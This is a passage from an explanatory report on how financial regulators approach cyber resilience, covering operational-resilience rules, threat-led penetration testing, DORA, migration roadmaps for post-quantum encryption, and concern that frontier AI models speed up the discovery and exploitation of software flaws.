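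Supervisors can separately demand more capital from a single bank whose controls they consider weak, which probably gives the bank a stronger incentive to improve than the formula does. But the extra capital is useful mainly as a penalty that ends when the bank fixes its systems. Moloney's "not necessarily" seems right. Capital is a reasonable second line of defence against the cost of an attack, but somebody still has to make sure the bank can keep operating.

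### Two hours to recover

From 2016, regulators built a second set of tools aimed at operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep its important services running or restore them in time. They began with the infrastructure that banks share. In June 2016 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a standard-setter for payment systems, and IOSCO published what they described as the first internationally agreed guidance on cyber security for the financial industry (CPMI-IOSCO, 2016). The guidance covers large payment systems, the depositories that record who owns securities, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers.

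Under CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016), these operators should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of that day, even in extreme but plausible scenarios. Settlement is the final exchange of money or securities. If it fails, firms counting on incoming payments may be unable to make their own, so a technical fault at one operator can quickly cause a cash shortage elsewhere. The guidance gave operators 12 months to draw up concrete plans.

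Two hours is a demanding target for recovering from a cyberattack. After a fire, an operator can usually switch to an undamaged copy of its systems in another city, but after a cyberattack that copy may contain the same malicious code, and restarting too early could spread it to every bank connected to the system. CPMI and IOSCO recognised this and told operators to use their judgement about when to resume. They also warned that an attack through a minor supplier could be as dangerous as one through a major supplier, which makes it hard to know where to look for weaknesses.

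The guidance did not add to existing standards, binding or non-binding, and national supervisors are responsible for making individual operators follow them. Six years later, CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022) reviewed 37 operators in 29 jurisdictions, using questionnaires they had answered in early 2021. A small number still had no plans to meet the two-hour target, which the reviewers called a serious issue of concern. Another small group had plans but admitted that they would miss the target in an extreme attack. Most operators did not include their critical suppliers or linked operators in tests of their recovery plans, and a significant majority did not test the integrity of their backup data after a major system change.

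These results may overstate how well prepared the industry was, because the operators volunteered and assessed themselves. Many reported no extreme scenario in which they would miss the target, but the reviewers suspected that some had considered only milder attacks. The reviewers also saw only anonymised answers, so they could not tell supervisors which operators lacked a plan, and the international bodies could not follow up with operators that appeared to be missing the target.

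### Planning for failure

The Basel Committee extended the same thinking to banks on 31 March 2021, when it announced seven principles for operational resilience. It said the principles aimed to make banks better able to withstand, adapt to and recover from severe events (Basel Committee, 2021). They cover governance, operational risk management, continuity planning, the mapping of dependencies, suppliers, incident management, and secure information technology.

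The Basel Committee's *Operational resilience* (2026), the current version of the text, says banks should assume that disruptions will happen, decide how much disruption they can tolerate in each critical operation, and map the people, technology and suppliers that the operation relies on. They should also protect critical data with measures such as offline backups on media that nobody can alter. An attacker who controls a bank's network cannot encrypt a backup that is disconnected from it.

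These instructions are sensible, but they are guidelines. The Committee's members have agreed to adopt its capital standards in full for internationally active banks, and the Committee checks each country's rules against those standards. The checks do not cover guidelines. International oversight is therefore stricter for the €1.47 billion than for the backup, even though the backup would do more to get a bank working again.

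Britain turned the idea into binding rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* explains how banks and insurers must identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each one. This is the maximum disruption the service can suffer before it endangers the firm or, for the larger firms, the country's financial stability. The tolerance must include a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day, and may include other measures, such as the number of transactions affected. The firm must be able to stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, even if it relies on an outside supplier.

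The UK's operational resilience rules took effect in March 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, enforces them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, applies similar rules to a wider group of firms, including payment companies. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply in full, according to *UK Operational Resilience rules*, which Blythe, Phythian-Adams and colleagues wrote for payment companies.

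A firm must ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when it sets its tolerance. This helps with new threats, because supervisors don't need to predict when a quantum computer will arrive before asking how long a bank could manage without its payment service. However, the PRA accepts that rapid technological change, which is what worried Moloney, may be a reason for a firm to miss its tolerance, because improvements take time.

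Time limits work for outages, which have a beginning and an end, but they also miss "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, which interrupt nothing. If forged signatures left a bank unable to tell genuine payment orders from fake ones, it might have to keep its payment service suspended. The PRA allows this when a firm cannot trust the underlying data. A 24-hour limit would add urgency, but the bank could not safely resume the service until it had another way to verify the orders.

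The Bank of England and the PRA have also examined how an outage at one firm would affect others. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that they concluded large payments between institutions may be too complex and specialised for customers to move to another provider. Even if a bank has good plans, customers who rely on it for these payments need their own plans in case it fails.

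### Attacking banks to test them

Because a firm's plans can assume defences that don't work, regulators have specialists attack selected firms under controlled conditions. They call this threat-led penetration testing. In CBEST, the British programme, one team first studies which criminals, hostile states or insiders might target the firm and how they would attack it. Another team then imitates them against the firm's live systems, without most of the staff knowing. The firm has to fix the weaknesses the testers find, and its regulators follow the results.

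The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises 13 of these tests. The testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords and administrator accounts with too much access. They also found passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, some firms had not separated their critical systems from the rest of the network, and some had weak encryption on stored data. The testers recorded 469 successful attack tactics, about 36 per test.

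The same firms had rated their own work on threat intelligence (collecting and using information about likely attackers) above the targets set for it. Those ratings covered a narrower subject than the attacks did, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason to have outsiders do the testing. The weaknesses are also ordinary. Attackers with AI could probably find them faster, but the remedies would still be the ones regulators already knew.

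The Bank of England and the other British regulators published these findings on 21 January 2026 and added no new requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). They had introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 so that more firms could run such tests.

The European Central Bank published its own framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Adoption was voluntary, but many national authorities adopted it, and authorities in one country could then accept a test done in another. EU law has since made threat-led tests compulsory for the more important firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for choosing these firms and the rules for each stage of a test.

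Penetration tests are the closest supervisors come to seeing how a bank copes with a determined attacker. They are much less useful for the two threats to encryption itself, because testers can only use methods that exist and that they know about. A test could approximate a break in the cryptography by giving the attacking team one of the bank's private keys. That would show how well the bank contains the damage, but not how long it would take to replace the encryption everywhere else.

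### Europe puts resilience into law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, brings most of these tools together in one law for banks, insurers, investment firms and many others. Unlike the Basel principles, it binds firms directly in every member state. National authorities enforce it, together with the European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks.

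The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes a firm's board responsible for approving and reviewing its continuity plans and setting the budget for digital resilience. The firm must keep an inventory of its information and equipment, including how the parts depend on each other, and assess its old systems at least once a year. It must be able to cut off parts of its network instantly to contain an attack. When it restores backup data using its own systems, it must use equipment kept separate from the original source. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup systems in their yearly continuity tests.

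Some of DORA's requirements would help a bank prepare for quantum computers, although lawmakers mainly had other dangers in mind. A complete inventory of systems is a good start towards a cryptographic inventory. DORA also requires firms to protect their cryptographic keys, which helps against a thief who tries to steal one from a server, but not against a quantum computer.

The most important firms must undergo threat-led tests at least every three years, a long interval when attackers' tools can change within months. All firms must report major incidents to their authority. The summary on EUR-Lex lists the criteria for judging an incident's impact, including the number of clients affected, its duration, its spread and the amount of data lost.

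### Suppliers that supervisors could not reach

Banks rent much of their computing from outside companies. Supervisors have long told banks to manage the risk of depending on these suppliers through contracts, due diligence and exit plans. But a single bank has little influence over a global cloud company, and it may not know that its competitors rely on the same data centre. Regulators use the term "critical third party" for a supplier whose failure could harm many financial firms at once.

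DORA gave EU authorities direct oversight of such companies. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU-level supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets chose them. The supervisors collected the registers of technology contracts that firms must keep, identified suppliers that supported critical services and would be hard to replace, and gave those suppliers a chance to respond. They published the list on 18 November 2025. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, it contained 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

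One of the three supervisors takes the lead for each company. It can investigate, demand information and inspect premises, and its powers extend outside the EU, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. It can fine a company for refusing to cooperate, but it can only recommend changes to how the company manages its risks. If the company ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. Suspending use of a leading cloud provider would disrupt the banks the law is meant to protect, so the authorities would have strong reasons to avoid it.

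Britain has had a comparable regime in law since the start of 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers it covers, and had not designated any by the end of 2025.

Oversight of suppliers matters for all three threats. A flaw in widely used cloud software could give an attacker access to many banks at once, and a bank that rents its systems must wait for the supplier to replace the encryption in them. The EU's list included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud services.

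### One attack, many reports

An international bank hit by a cyberattack may have to notify authorities in a dozen countries. Each may have its own form, deadline and definition of a serious incident, and meeting these requirements takes up the time of staff who are trying to stop the attack. The differences also make it hard for authorities to compare reports and notice that the same attacker has hit several banks.

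The FSB has worked on this problem for years, starting with shared definitions in its *Cyber Lexicon*. In April 2025 it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of fields for reporting cyberattacks and other operational incidents. A bank could fill in the fields once and send the same machine-readable report to several authorities. FIRE is voluntary, like the FSB's other work. Each authority decides whether to use it and which fields to require, so banks will save little time unless many authorities adopt it.

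Some countries have yet to simplify their domestic reporting. The Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Resilience* page summarises reviews of Spain and the Netherlands, which the FSB had scheduled for 18 and 21 November 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Stability Matters* (2025). The FSB recommended that Spain establish a single national channel for incident reports. It asked the Dutch authorities to expand testing and review how they share information. It said both countries needed a national analysis of their suppliers or supplier registers. Spain and the Netherlands are wealthy EU members already subject to DORA, so other jurisdictions may well have larger gaps.

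FIRE, like any reporting system, depends on victims noticing an incident. It could help authorities spot a wave of AI-assisted break-ins if banks detect them, but it would do little about harvested data, because banks would not know the data had been taken.

### What authorities still could not see in 2025

*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) on 10 October 2025, examined how well authorities were tracking AI. The FSB had surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most of the authorities collected some data on how financial firms were using AI, but the FSB concluded that their monitoring was "still at an early stage".

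Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Most of the reporting exercises were voluntary, which tends to leave out the firms with the least to gain from answering. Authorities did not share a definition of AI. Some banks that bought a model and modified it reported it as a supplier's model, while others reported it as their own, so the figures were not a reliable measure of how much the industry depended on a few developers. Respondents also struggled to monitor AI suppliers that fell outside financial supervision.

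Many authorities collected general reports of cyber incidents, and several asked firms about weaknesses related to AI. AI's role in an incident was often hard to identify from the general reports, partly because a bank may never learn whether an attacker had help from a model. The FSB also focused mainly on the AI that financial firms use themselves. Attackers can use AI against a bank that has never bought an AI product, so even a complete survey of adoption would have measured only part of the risk.

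The authorities the FSB interviewed preferred to keep their rules technology-neutral and to write AI-specific ones only if necessary. There is a good case for this, because the weaknesses found in the CBEST tests need fixing whether a person or an AI model exploits them, and rules about particular models would soon be out of date. But neutral rules are less helpful if supervisors don't notice that the threat has changed. Supervisors may then keep testing firms against last year's attacks, and annual data collection made this more likely.

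Some US authorities lacked legal powers as well as data. Federal banking regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has no equivalent authority over their suppliers. In its December 2025 annual report, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the main US financial regulators, asked Congress to change this. PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* (2025) reports that the Council wanted the agency to have adequate powers to examine and enforce rules on third-party risks at the firms it supervises. The Council also supported joint examinations of suppliers by the banking regulators. It noted that cyber incidents had not yet seriously disrupted the financial system, but warned that some critical suppliers would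 be hard to replace if an attack succeeded.

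## The plans to move banks to quantum-safe encryption

By 2025 supervisors could inspect a bank's backups and have specialists attack its systems, but few had asked when it would replace its encryption. Between July 2025 and November 2026, central bank researchers, cyber experts from the G7 group of large advanced economies, the Swiss financial supervisor and the world's securities regulators all addressed that question. They largely agree on what banks should do, but most of them cannot compel banks to act, and the Swiss supervisor's survey suggests that most institutions had not begun.

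### The work inside a bank

*Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025) describes the move to quantum-safe encryption from start to finish. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published the paper in July 2025, but the views in it are its eight authors' own.

The job begins with the cryptographic inventory. Software can scan much of a bank's network, list the methods in use and flag the weak ones, but staff may still have to check older systems by hand. The inventory also has to cover much more than the bank's own applications. Auer and colleagues' list of things that may need changing includes routers, smart cards, operating systems, browsers, email, databases, backups, staff logins and hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which banks keep their most valuable keys.

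The bank then ranks its systems and data by how sensitive they are and how long they must stay protected (the x in Mosca's inequality). Long-running contracts need attention at this stage because a mortgage signed electronically this year may still be running when a quantum computer can forge the signature. The bank could then struggle to prove that the signature is genuine. It can avoid this by having the contract signed again with a quantum-safe method before the old method fails.

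Much of the cryptography in the inventory will belong to other companies. A cloud provider may update its connections without any work by the bank, but the bank may need to rebuild old programs it wrote itself. Auer and colleagues advise banks to put quantum-safe requirements into their purchasing rules and service contracts, and to check that suppliers' timetables fit their own.

Testing should start early, on systems of varying complexity. In a 2023 experiment called Project Leap, the BIS, the Bank of France and Germany's Bundesbank used PQC to build an encrypted tunnel between the two central banks and sent payment messages through it. This showed that PQC can be used for payment traffic. However, it was much easier than a real migration because the central banks were building one new link between willing partners, whereas a commercial bank has to change thousands of old links while customers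 are using them.

During the transition, many banks will run old and new methods together. In a typical hybrid connection, the two computers agree on one secret using elliptic curves and another using ML-KEM, then combine the secrets to make the AES key, so a flaw in one method doesn't expose the key.

Security agencies disagree about whether hybrid encryption is worth the trouble. The German and French agencies want organisations to use PQC only in hybrid form where possible. The US National Security Agency (NSA) doesn't require hybrids for national security systems because it trusts the new methods on their own. The argument against requiring hybrids is that they risk programming errors and may prolong the transition. Both positions are reasonable, but an international bank may have to build systems that satisfy both.

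The last step is to switch off the old methods, which a bank can't do alone. If it stops accepting RSA before its counterparties are ready, it can no longer exchange payments with them. But waiting for the slowest counterparty leaves that connection open to attack. Auer and colleagues therefore want everyone who uses an old protocol to agree on a cut-off date, or to make migrated and unmigrated systems able to work together.

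### Why it takes years

The replacement of SHA-1, a widely used hash function, shows how slow such changes can be. Its successor, SHA-2, became available in 2002, when researchers were beginning to find weaknesses in SHA-1. A practical attack followed in 2017. NIST retired SHA-1 in 2022 but set a deadline of 31 December 2030 for phasing it out, 28 years after the replacement appeared. Some of that delay was surely procrastination. But the change was easier than the one banks now face, because a common SHA-2 fingerprint is only 12 bytes longer than SHA-1's 20 bytes. Replacing an elliptic-curve signature with the smallest version of ML-DSA increases the signature's size from 64 bytes to 2,420.

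Many secure web connections still use version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that sets up encryption between a browser and a server. Version 1.2 doesn't support post-quantum methods, so a bank has to upgrade systems that use it to version 1.3 before it can make them quantum-safe.

Small devices such as payment terminals are another problem, because they have to respond quickly and the new methods need more computing power and memory. A further signature method, FN-DSA, would reduce signatures to 666 bytes, but it relies on floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement securely and needs special hardware to run fast. For some banks, the only practical answer may be to replace the devices, which they will usually want to do when the equipment is due for renewal.

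In May 2026, the G7 Central Bank Quantum Technologies Working Group similarly wrote in *Preparing for Quantum Technologies* that migration was "not a simple substitution exercise", because cryptography runs through hardware, software and operating procedures, and every change has to work with outside firms. The group expected systems with different cryptographic standards to coexist for a time, which would complicate operations.

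### Two roadmaps that bind nobody

Auer and colleagues also proposed a plan for the whole financial system. Central banks and supervisors would first explain the problem to firms and assess which data and systems matter most. Firms and authorities would then agree on a timeline and on the technical choices everyone must share, such as algorithms, key sizes and the use of hybrids. Supervisors would monitor firms as they carried out the work, and the process would end with system-wide stress tests and simulated attacks.

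The case for planning at this level is that banks are connected, so an attacker may be able to use an unprepared firm to reach a prepared one. The main drawback is delay, since dozens of organisations have to agree before some of the work can start. Auer and colleagues still wanted firms to begin immediately, citing a 2024 survey in which 27% of experts expected a cryptographically relevant quantum computer within 10 years and 50% within 15.

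They also asked regulators to check whether existing law was adequate. They found two helpful provisions in DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, though neither requires a bank to replace anything. Firms must continuously monitor how new technology might affect their security and keep an inventory of their digital certificates, the files that link a public key to its owner.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026), which advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors, published its own roadmap on 13 January. It has six phases, with suggested work for authorities as well as firms:

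| Phase | Financial firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness and preparation | Brief executives, assign roles, map critical systems and data | Understand the risks and explain them |
| 2. Discovery and inventory | List cryptography and suppliers, identify gaps in skills and technology | Assess how prepared the sector is |
| 3. Risk assessment and planning | Write migration plans for critical and less critical functions | Guide firms and consult authorities abroad |
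| 4. Migration execution | Install the new methods, starting with priority functions | Monitor progress and remove obstacles |
| 5. Migration testing | Test the changed systems, including jointly with other firms | Bring quantum risk into regulation and crisis exercises, as appropriate |
| 6. Validation and monitoring | Keep checking, and adopt new standards | Adapt policy as the threat changes |

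The phases may overlap, and firms may return to earlier ones. The group suggested 2035 as a target for the whole financial sector and 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems. It based these dates on existing national guidance, expert opinion on when a capable quantum computer might arrive, and firms' accounts of how long they would need.

The roadmap includes a disclaimer that it "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", and the group called its time range "non-authoritative". The group also let private firms mainly decide for themselves which of their systems are critical. A bank with a short list of critical systems could therefore meet the 2032 target and still have most of its work left to do.

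This caution is understandable because the G7 group has no power over banks, its members' legal systems differ, and a fixed date might turn out to be wrong. But supervisors can't discipline a bank for missing a date that the G7 offered only for consideration. They need a legal basis in their own country, either a new rule or, as the Swiss supervisor chose, an existing one broad enough to cover encryption.

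### What Swiss institutions told their supervisor

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) surveyed 60 banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures between November 2025 and January 2026. It published the results on 9 July in Guidance 05/2026. In the accompanying press release, FINMA (2026) concluded that institutions were aware of the risk but that most lacked a clear roadmap and were not planning far enough ahead.

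Ivezic (2026) reported in *FINMA Quantum Guidance Puts a Mid-2027 Date on Swiss PQC Roadmaps* that, according to the guidance, 69% of the institutions surveyed expected the cyber risks of quantum computing to become relevant to them within seven years, including 17% who expected this within three. About two-thirds thought that within 10 years a quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 in less than a day.

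Despite these expectations, about 72% of the institutions had neither planned nor carried out any measures for quantum-safe encryption. In the other 28%, senior management or the board had made a strategic decision, and 20% of all the institutions also had a project under way. Only 8% had a specific roadmap. Around half planned to draw one up within one to three years, and the remaining 43% had not decided whether to do so.

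The institutions seemed to know what the work would involve. About three-quarters saw high value in a cryptographic inventory, and a similar share rated crypto-agility as important or very important. Some 60% were in touch with their software suppliers about the transition or planned to be. The lack of action is therefore unlikely to stem from ignorance, and more plausibly reflects annual budgets that put other projects ahead of a risk several years away.

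The survey's percentages give every institution equal weight, however much business it does, so a few very large banks could be well ahead without changing the percentages much. The 8% is only about five of the 60 institutions. They typically expected to need four to five years to protect their critical data and processes, but so few answers are a weak basis for estimating how long everyone else will take.

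Ivezic, whose company advises organisations on quantum security, thought even the best-prepared institutions might be too optimistic. He cited a December 2025 study that estimated a full migration would take 5 to 7 years for a small enterprise, 8 to 12 for a medium one and at least 12 to 15 for a large one. These estimates cover more work than the Swiss figure, which leaves out everything that isn't critical. But a large bank that started a full migration in 2027 and took 12 years would finish in 2039.

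Even on the institutions' own expectations, a bank that writes its roadmap in 2028 and needs five years would not protect its critical data until 2033. If a quantum computer can break RSA-2048 by 2036, the bank would be in time to prevent forgery in those systems but too late to protect many of its secrets. A client file sent with today's encryption in 2032 that must stay confidential for 20 years needs protection until 2052. Anyone who copied it could read it from 2036, 16 years too early. Swiss private banks have more to lose from this than most, because their business depends on keeping families' affairs confidential for generations.

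These figures were almost a year old when Moloney spoke. Netzwoche's *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026) reports that FINMA raised cyber risk again at the start of December, but that warning was about AI making attacks faster and more precise, and about dependence on a few outside suppliers. No newer FINMA survey on quantum computing has turned up. The 72% therefore shows where institutions stood before they read FINMA's guidance, and some have presumably started work since.

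### What FINMA asked for

FINMA recommended that each institution have a roadmap for moving to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, based on a strategy adopted by its board. The roadmap should include target dates for critical business processes and for the complete migration. FINMA let institutions choose those dates, so one could follow the recommendation and still pick a date in the 2040s.

An institution should also examine every business process and compile an inventory that covers systems run by suppliers as well as its own. It should identify the data that need long-term protection, migrate those first, and consider hybrid methods for the short to medium term. Because FINMA assumed that today's secure algorithms, including the post-quantum ones, may one day need replacing, it recommended that institutions insist on crypto-agility whenever they buy or develop a system.

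The recommendation on suppliers may have the quickest effect. FINMA wants institutions to require crypto-agility in new outsourcing contracts for software and data, and to add it to existing contracts as early as they can. As Ivezic pointed out, Swiss banks buy from a fairly small group of companies, so those companies could soon get the same demand from many customers at once. A bank that outsources a function remains responsible for it, even if the supplier's encryption fails.

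FINMA did not cover quantum key distribution, which some companies sell as an alternative to PQC. Quantum key distribution uses the physics of light to deliver keys, and in principle its security doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. Auer and colleagues noted that it needs special equipment and dedicated lines, and that it can't confirm who is at the other end. Several national security agencies prefer PQC for these reasons. Singapore's central bank has been more open to the technology and in 2024 advised financial institutions to consider both.

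FINMA's guidance argued that Switzerland's general rules on governance and risk management already cover quantum risk, and that many institutions need to improve to keep complying with them. It creates no new law. CMS's *FINMA guidance warns Swiss financial institutions should prepare for post-quantum cyber risks* explains that FINMA will include the subject in its ongoing supervision but does not require an immediate full migration. A bank without a roadmap in late 2027 would not be breaking a rule about roadmaps, but it might have to convince its supervisor that it was managing its operational risks properly. This gives FINMA more influence over individual firms than the G7 group has, and FINMA gained it without waiting for legislation or an international agreement.

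### IOSCO's call for immediate action

IOSCO, which Moloney ran until 2024, published a report on quantum risks on 19 November 2026, two weeks before his speech. IOSCO warned that a quantum computer could break into secure communications and disrupt financial markets within five years, and urged the industry to take "immediate action", according to Landymore (2026), in *Watchdog Warns of Quantum-Powered Hackers Who Could Crack the Financial System*.

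Five years would mean 2031, which is at the early end of the expert estimates. IOSCO was describing a possibility rather than making a forecast, but a serious possibility is enough reason for a regulator to prepare. If the quantum computer arrives in 2031, a bank working towards 2035 will have done much of the work but will still have unprotected systems.

IOSCO wanted firms to draw up migration plans, test new encryption methods and assess their suppliers' software and cloud services, according to 中财网's *量子计算5年内或破金融加密 IOSCO敦促行业立即启动迁移* (2026), a Chinese news summary. IOSCO judged that the industry as a whole was still at an early stage of preparation, consistent with FINMA's findings in Switzerland. It also warned about "quantum washing", in which companies exaggerate how mature their quantum technology is. Investors put $12.6 billion into quantum start-ups in 2025, which gives companies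 a financial incentive to exaggerate.

IOSCO considered crypto-assets especially vulnerable. A bank's management can order an upgrade, but participants in a decentralised blockchain have to agree on the change and coordinate it themselves. CoinLab's *IOSCO warns quantum upgrade will be hard for blockchains* (2026) reports that post-quantum signatures are 35 to 40 times larger than elliptic-curve ones. The extra size is a greater problem for a blockchain because many computers have to pass on and store every transaction. With these signatures, a test version of the Solana blockchain could handle about 90% fewer transactions. That loss would make many current uses of such a network impractical, so developers will probably have to redesign more than the signatures.

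IOSCO's 63-page report named Ethereum and Solana but not Bitcoin (Reiner, 2026, *IOSCO quantum warning names Ethereum and Solana, not bitcoin*). The omission shouldn't reassure Bitcoin's owners, because Reiner pointed out that Bitcoin may have the most exposed keys of all.

### The dates and whom they bind

By late 2026 a bank could choose from a confusing number of target years. Landymore reported that in March Google had brought its own date forward to 2029, and that two executive orders President Trump signed in June moved the US government's target from 2035 to 2031. Ivezic compared FINMA's date with those of the EU and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

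| Who set the date | What should happen by then | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2029: move its own systems to quantum-resistant methods | Google only, by its own choice |
| United States, executive orders of June 2026 | 2031, previously 2035: move government systems to PQC | Federal agencies; no direct duty for private banks |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2028: finish inventories and plans; 2031: migrate high-priority systems; 2035: migrate everything | Nobody in law; it is guidance for UK organisations |
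| EU coordinated roadmap | End of 2026: start work and have national plans; 2030: migrate high-risk uses; 2035: migrate as many systems as feasible | No bank directly; it is a common plan for member states |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | 2030–32: migrate the most critical financial systems; 2035: migrate the sector | Nobody |
| FINMA | Mid-2027: have a roadmap; no end date | Nobody in law, but FINMA will raise it with the firms it supervises |

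The table mixes different kinds of deadline, so the earliest date isn't necessarily the strictest. FINMA's deadline is only for a plan, while Google's is for finishing the work. Britain's three dates are perhaps the most useful for a bank's project managers, because they separate planning, urgent systems and the rest. The Bank of England has also stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable, Clancy (2026) reported in late November in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*.

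No private bank is legally required to change its encryption by any of the six dates. The clearest legal duties fall on US federal agencies, which have also had to list and rank their vulnerable systems under a December 2022 law, according to SIF's *Action Plan to a Quantum Safe Financial Future*, a Swiss government paper.

Deadlines that don't bind banks can still help them, because governments and banks buy many of the same products. From January 2027, the NSA's rules will restrict new purchases for US national security systems to equipment that supports quantum-resistant methods. France's cybersecurity agency has set a 2027 cut-off for the products it certifies. A manufacturer that updates its security modules for these customers will probably sell the same ones to banks. Google is also one of the cloud companies that financial firms already depend on. Foreign purchasing rules won't speed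 up the work banks must still do to replace the encryption in programs they wrote themselves.

### The exchanges' objection

Some in finance doubt that the matter is so pressing. In January 2026 the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), which represents more than 250 exchanges and clearing houses, wrote that some of the regulatory pressure "may be premature given the current state of the technology". WFE's *Regulatory Signals and Industry Perspectives on Quantum Computing Preparedness* (2026) cites a preliminary survey in which members regarded the risks of generative AI as far more urgent than those of quantum computing. AI took up most of their attention and investment. Ransomware, general cyber resilience and dependence on cloud companies also often took priority over quantum computing in their budgets.

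Most members expected a quantum computer that could break today's encryption to be five to ten years away or more. Many were reluctant to commit money until the timing was clearer or the standards had settled, because they feared adopting a method they would later have to abandon. A minority had begun preliminary risk assessments, and a few were considering an inventory.

The WFE wrote that its cybersecurity working group had conducted the survey "recently", and didn't say how many members responded. It said several members planned more active assessments "next year", which suggests that they answered in 2025. If so, the survey came before the lower qubit estimates of 2026, Google's 2029 target, the American executive orders and IOSCO's warning. It is good evidence of what exchanges thought at the end of 2025, but some may well have changed their minds since.

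The exchanges have a point about urgency. Criminals can already use AI to attack an exchange, and a successful ransomware attack could stop trading at any time, but nobody can yet attack an exchange with a quantum computer. The same security specialists handle both problems, so a clearing house would be making a mistake if it neglected its backups to replace its encryption early.

However, one threat being more urgent doesn't settle when to start on the other. If the exchanges are right and the machine is 10 years away, and migration takes seven, Mosca's inequality puts at risk any data that must stay secret for more than three years. If the machine is five years away, the short end of their range, the migration would not be finished in time to prevent forgery. An exchange can restore a system after a ransomware attack, but it can't take back encrypted records that someone has already copied.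 The WFE itself noted that exchanges and clearing houses keep sensitive data for decades, which adds to the risk from "harvest now, decrypt later" and to the need for early planning.

The Global Financial Markets Association, which lobbies for large banks and other financial firms, took a very different position from the exchanges. In October 2025 it called banks' migration "not a future problem but a present operational necessity" (GFMA 2025). The difference may partly reflect the data that banks and exchanges hold. Exchanges publish many of their prices and trades within moments, whereas a bank's client files can stay sensitive for a lifetime. An exchange may therefore have more reason to worry about forged instructions than about stolen secrets, and forgery becomes possible only once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

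Fear of choosing the wrong method gives firms more reason to pursue crypto-agility, the ability to change encryption methods easily, than to delay. An exchange can find out where it uses RSA, make those systems easier to change, and ask suppliers about their plans without knowing which algorithm will last. The WFE agreed that this groundwork was necessary and wanted firms to pace it sensibly. It therefore disagrees with the regulators mostly about how many people and how much money to assign to the work now. The cheapest parts, the inventory and the supplier contracts, also have to come first.

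## How frontier AI became the most immediate cyber concern in 2026

The exchanges that ranked AI above quantum computing soon had more evidence for their view. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that could find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company held back a general release and gave access to a limited group of mostly American organisations so they could start repairing their software before others had similar tools.

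Mythos worried finance officials because it was good at finding programmers' mistakes, which post-quantum cryptography does nothing to prevent.

### The April meetings

The model became a major topic at that month's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Claims Journal reported concern about autonomous cyberattacks and about who had access to the model. Financial systems outside the United States had very little access, which put them at a disadvantage. Banks with access could search their own software for flaws and fix them, while other banks had to wait for someone else to find the flaws and issue a fix. Supervisors without access had to judge the danger largely from other people's accounts.

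FSB representatives discussed Mythos during the same week. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who heads the FSB committee that monitors risks, said the FSB would collect and share what its members knew "so that everybody is working with the right information". Officials still had to work out how serious the threat was compared with others, such as private credit (lending by funds instead of banks) and the global energy crisis.

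Macklem said there was no immediate attack or crisis, but that AI let attackers find and exploit flaws faster, so firms needed mature cyber defences. Sharing information was a sensible first step for a body with no power over banks or AI companies, and it didn't require members to agree on a policy. But members could share only what they already knew, and describing what Mythos could do would not fix the flaws in any firm's software.

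### Speed, scale and economics

By August the Financial Stability Board (2026) had described the problem more precisely, writing in its summary of Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20 that frontier AI may be able to alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Faster patching deals with only some of these three changes.

When a supplier discovers a flaw in its software, it publishes an update, called a patch, to fix it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but an AI model that reads code well can do much of the work far faster.

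Banks install patches slowly for good reasons. Staff have to find every machine that runs the program, test the patch on a copy of the system, get approval from the people responsible for connected systems, and wait for a quiet period, often a weekend. Suppose this takes a bank 25 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack, the bank finishes patching five days before they are ready. If they need five days, the bank is exposed for 20 days, and if they need one day, it is exposed for 24.

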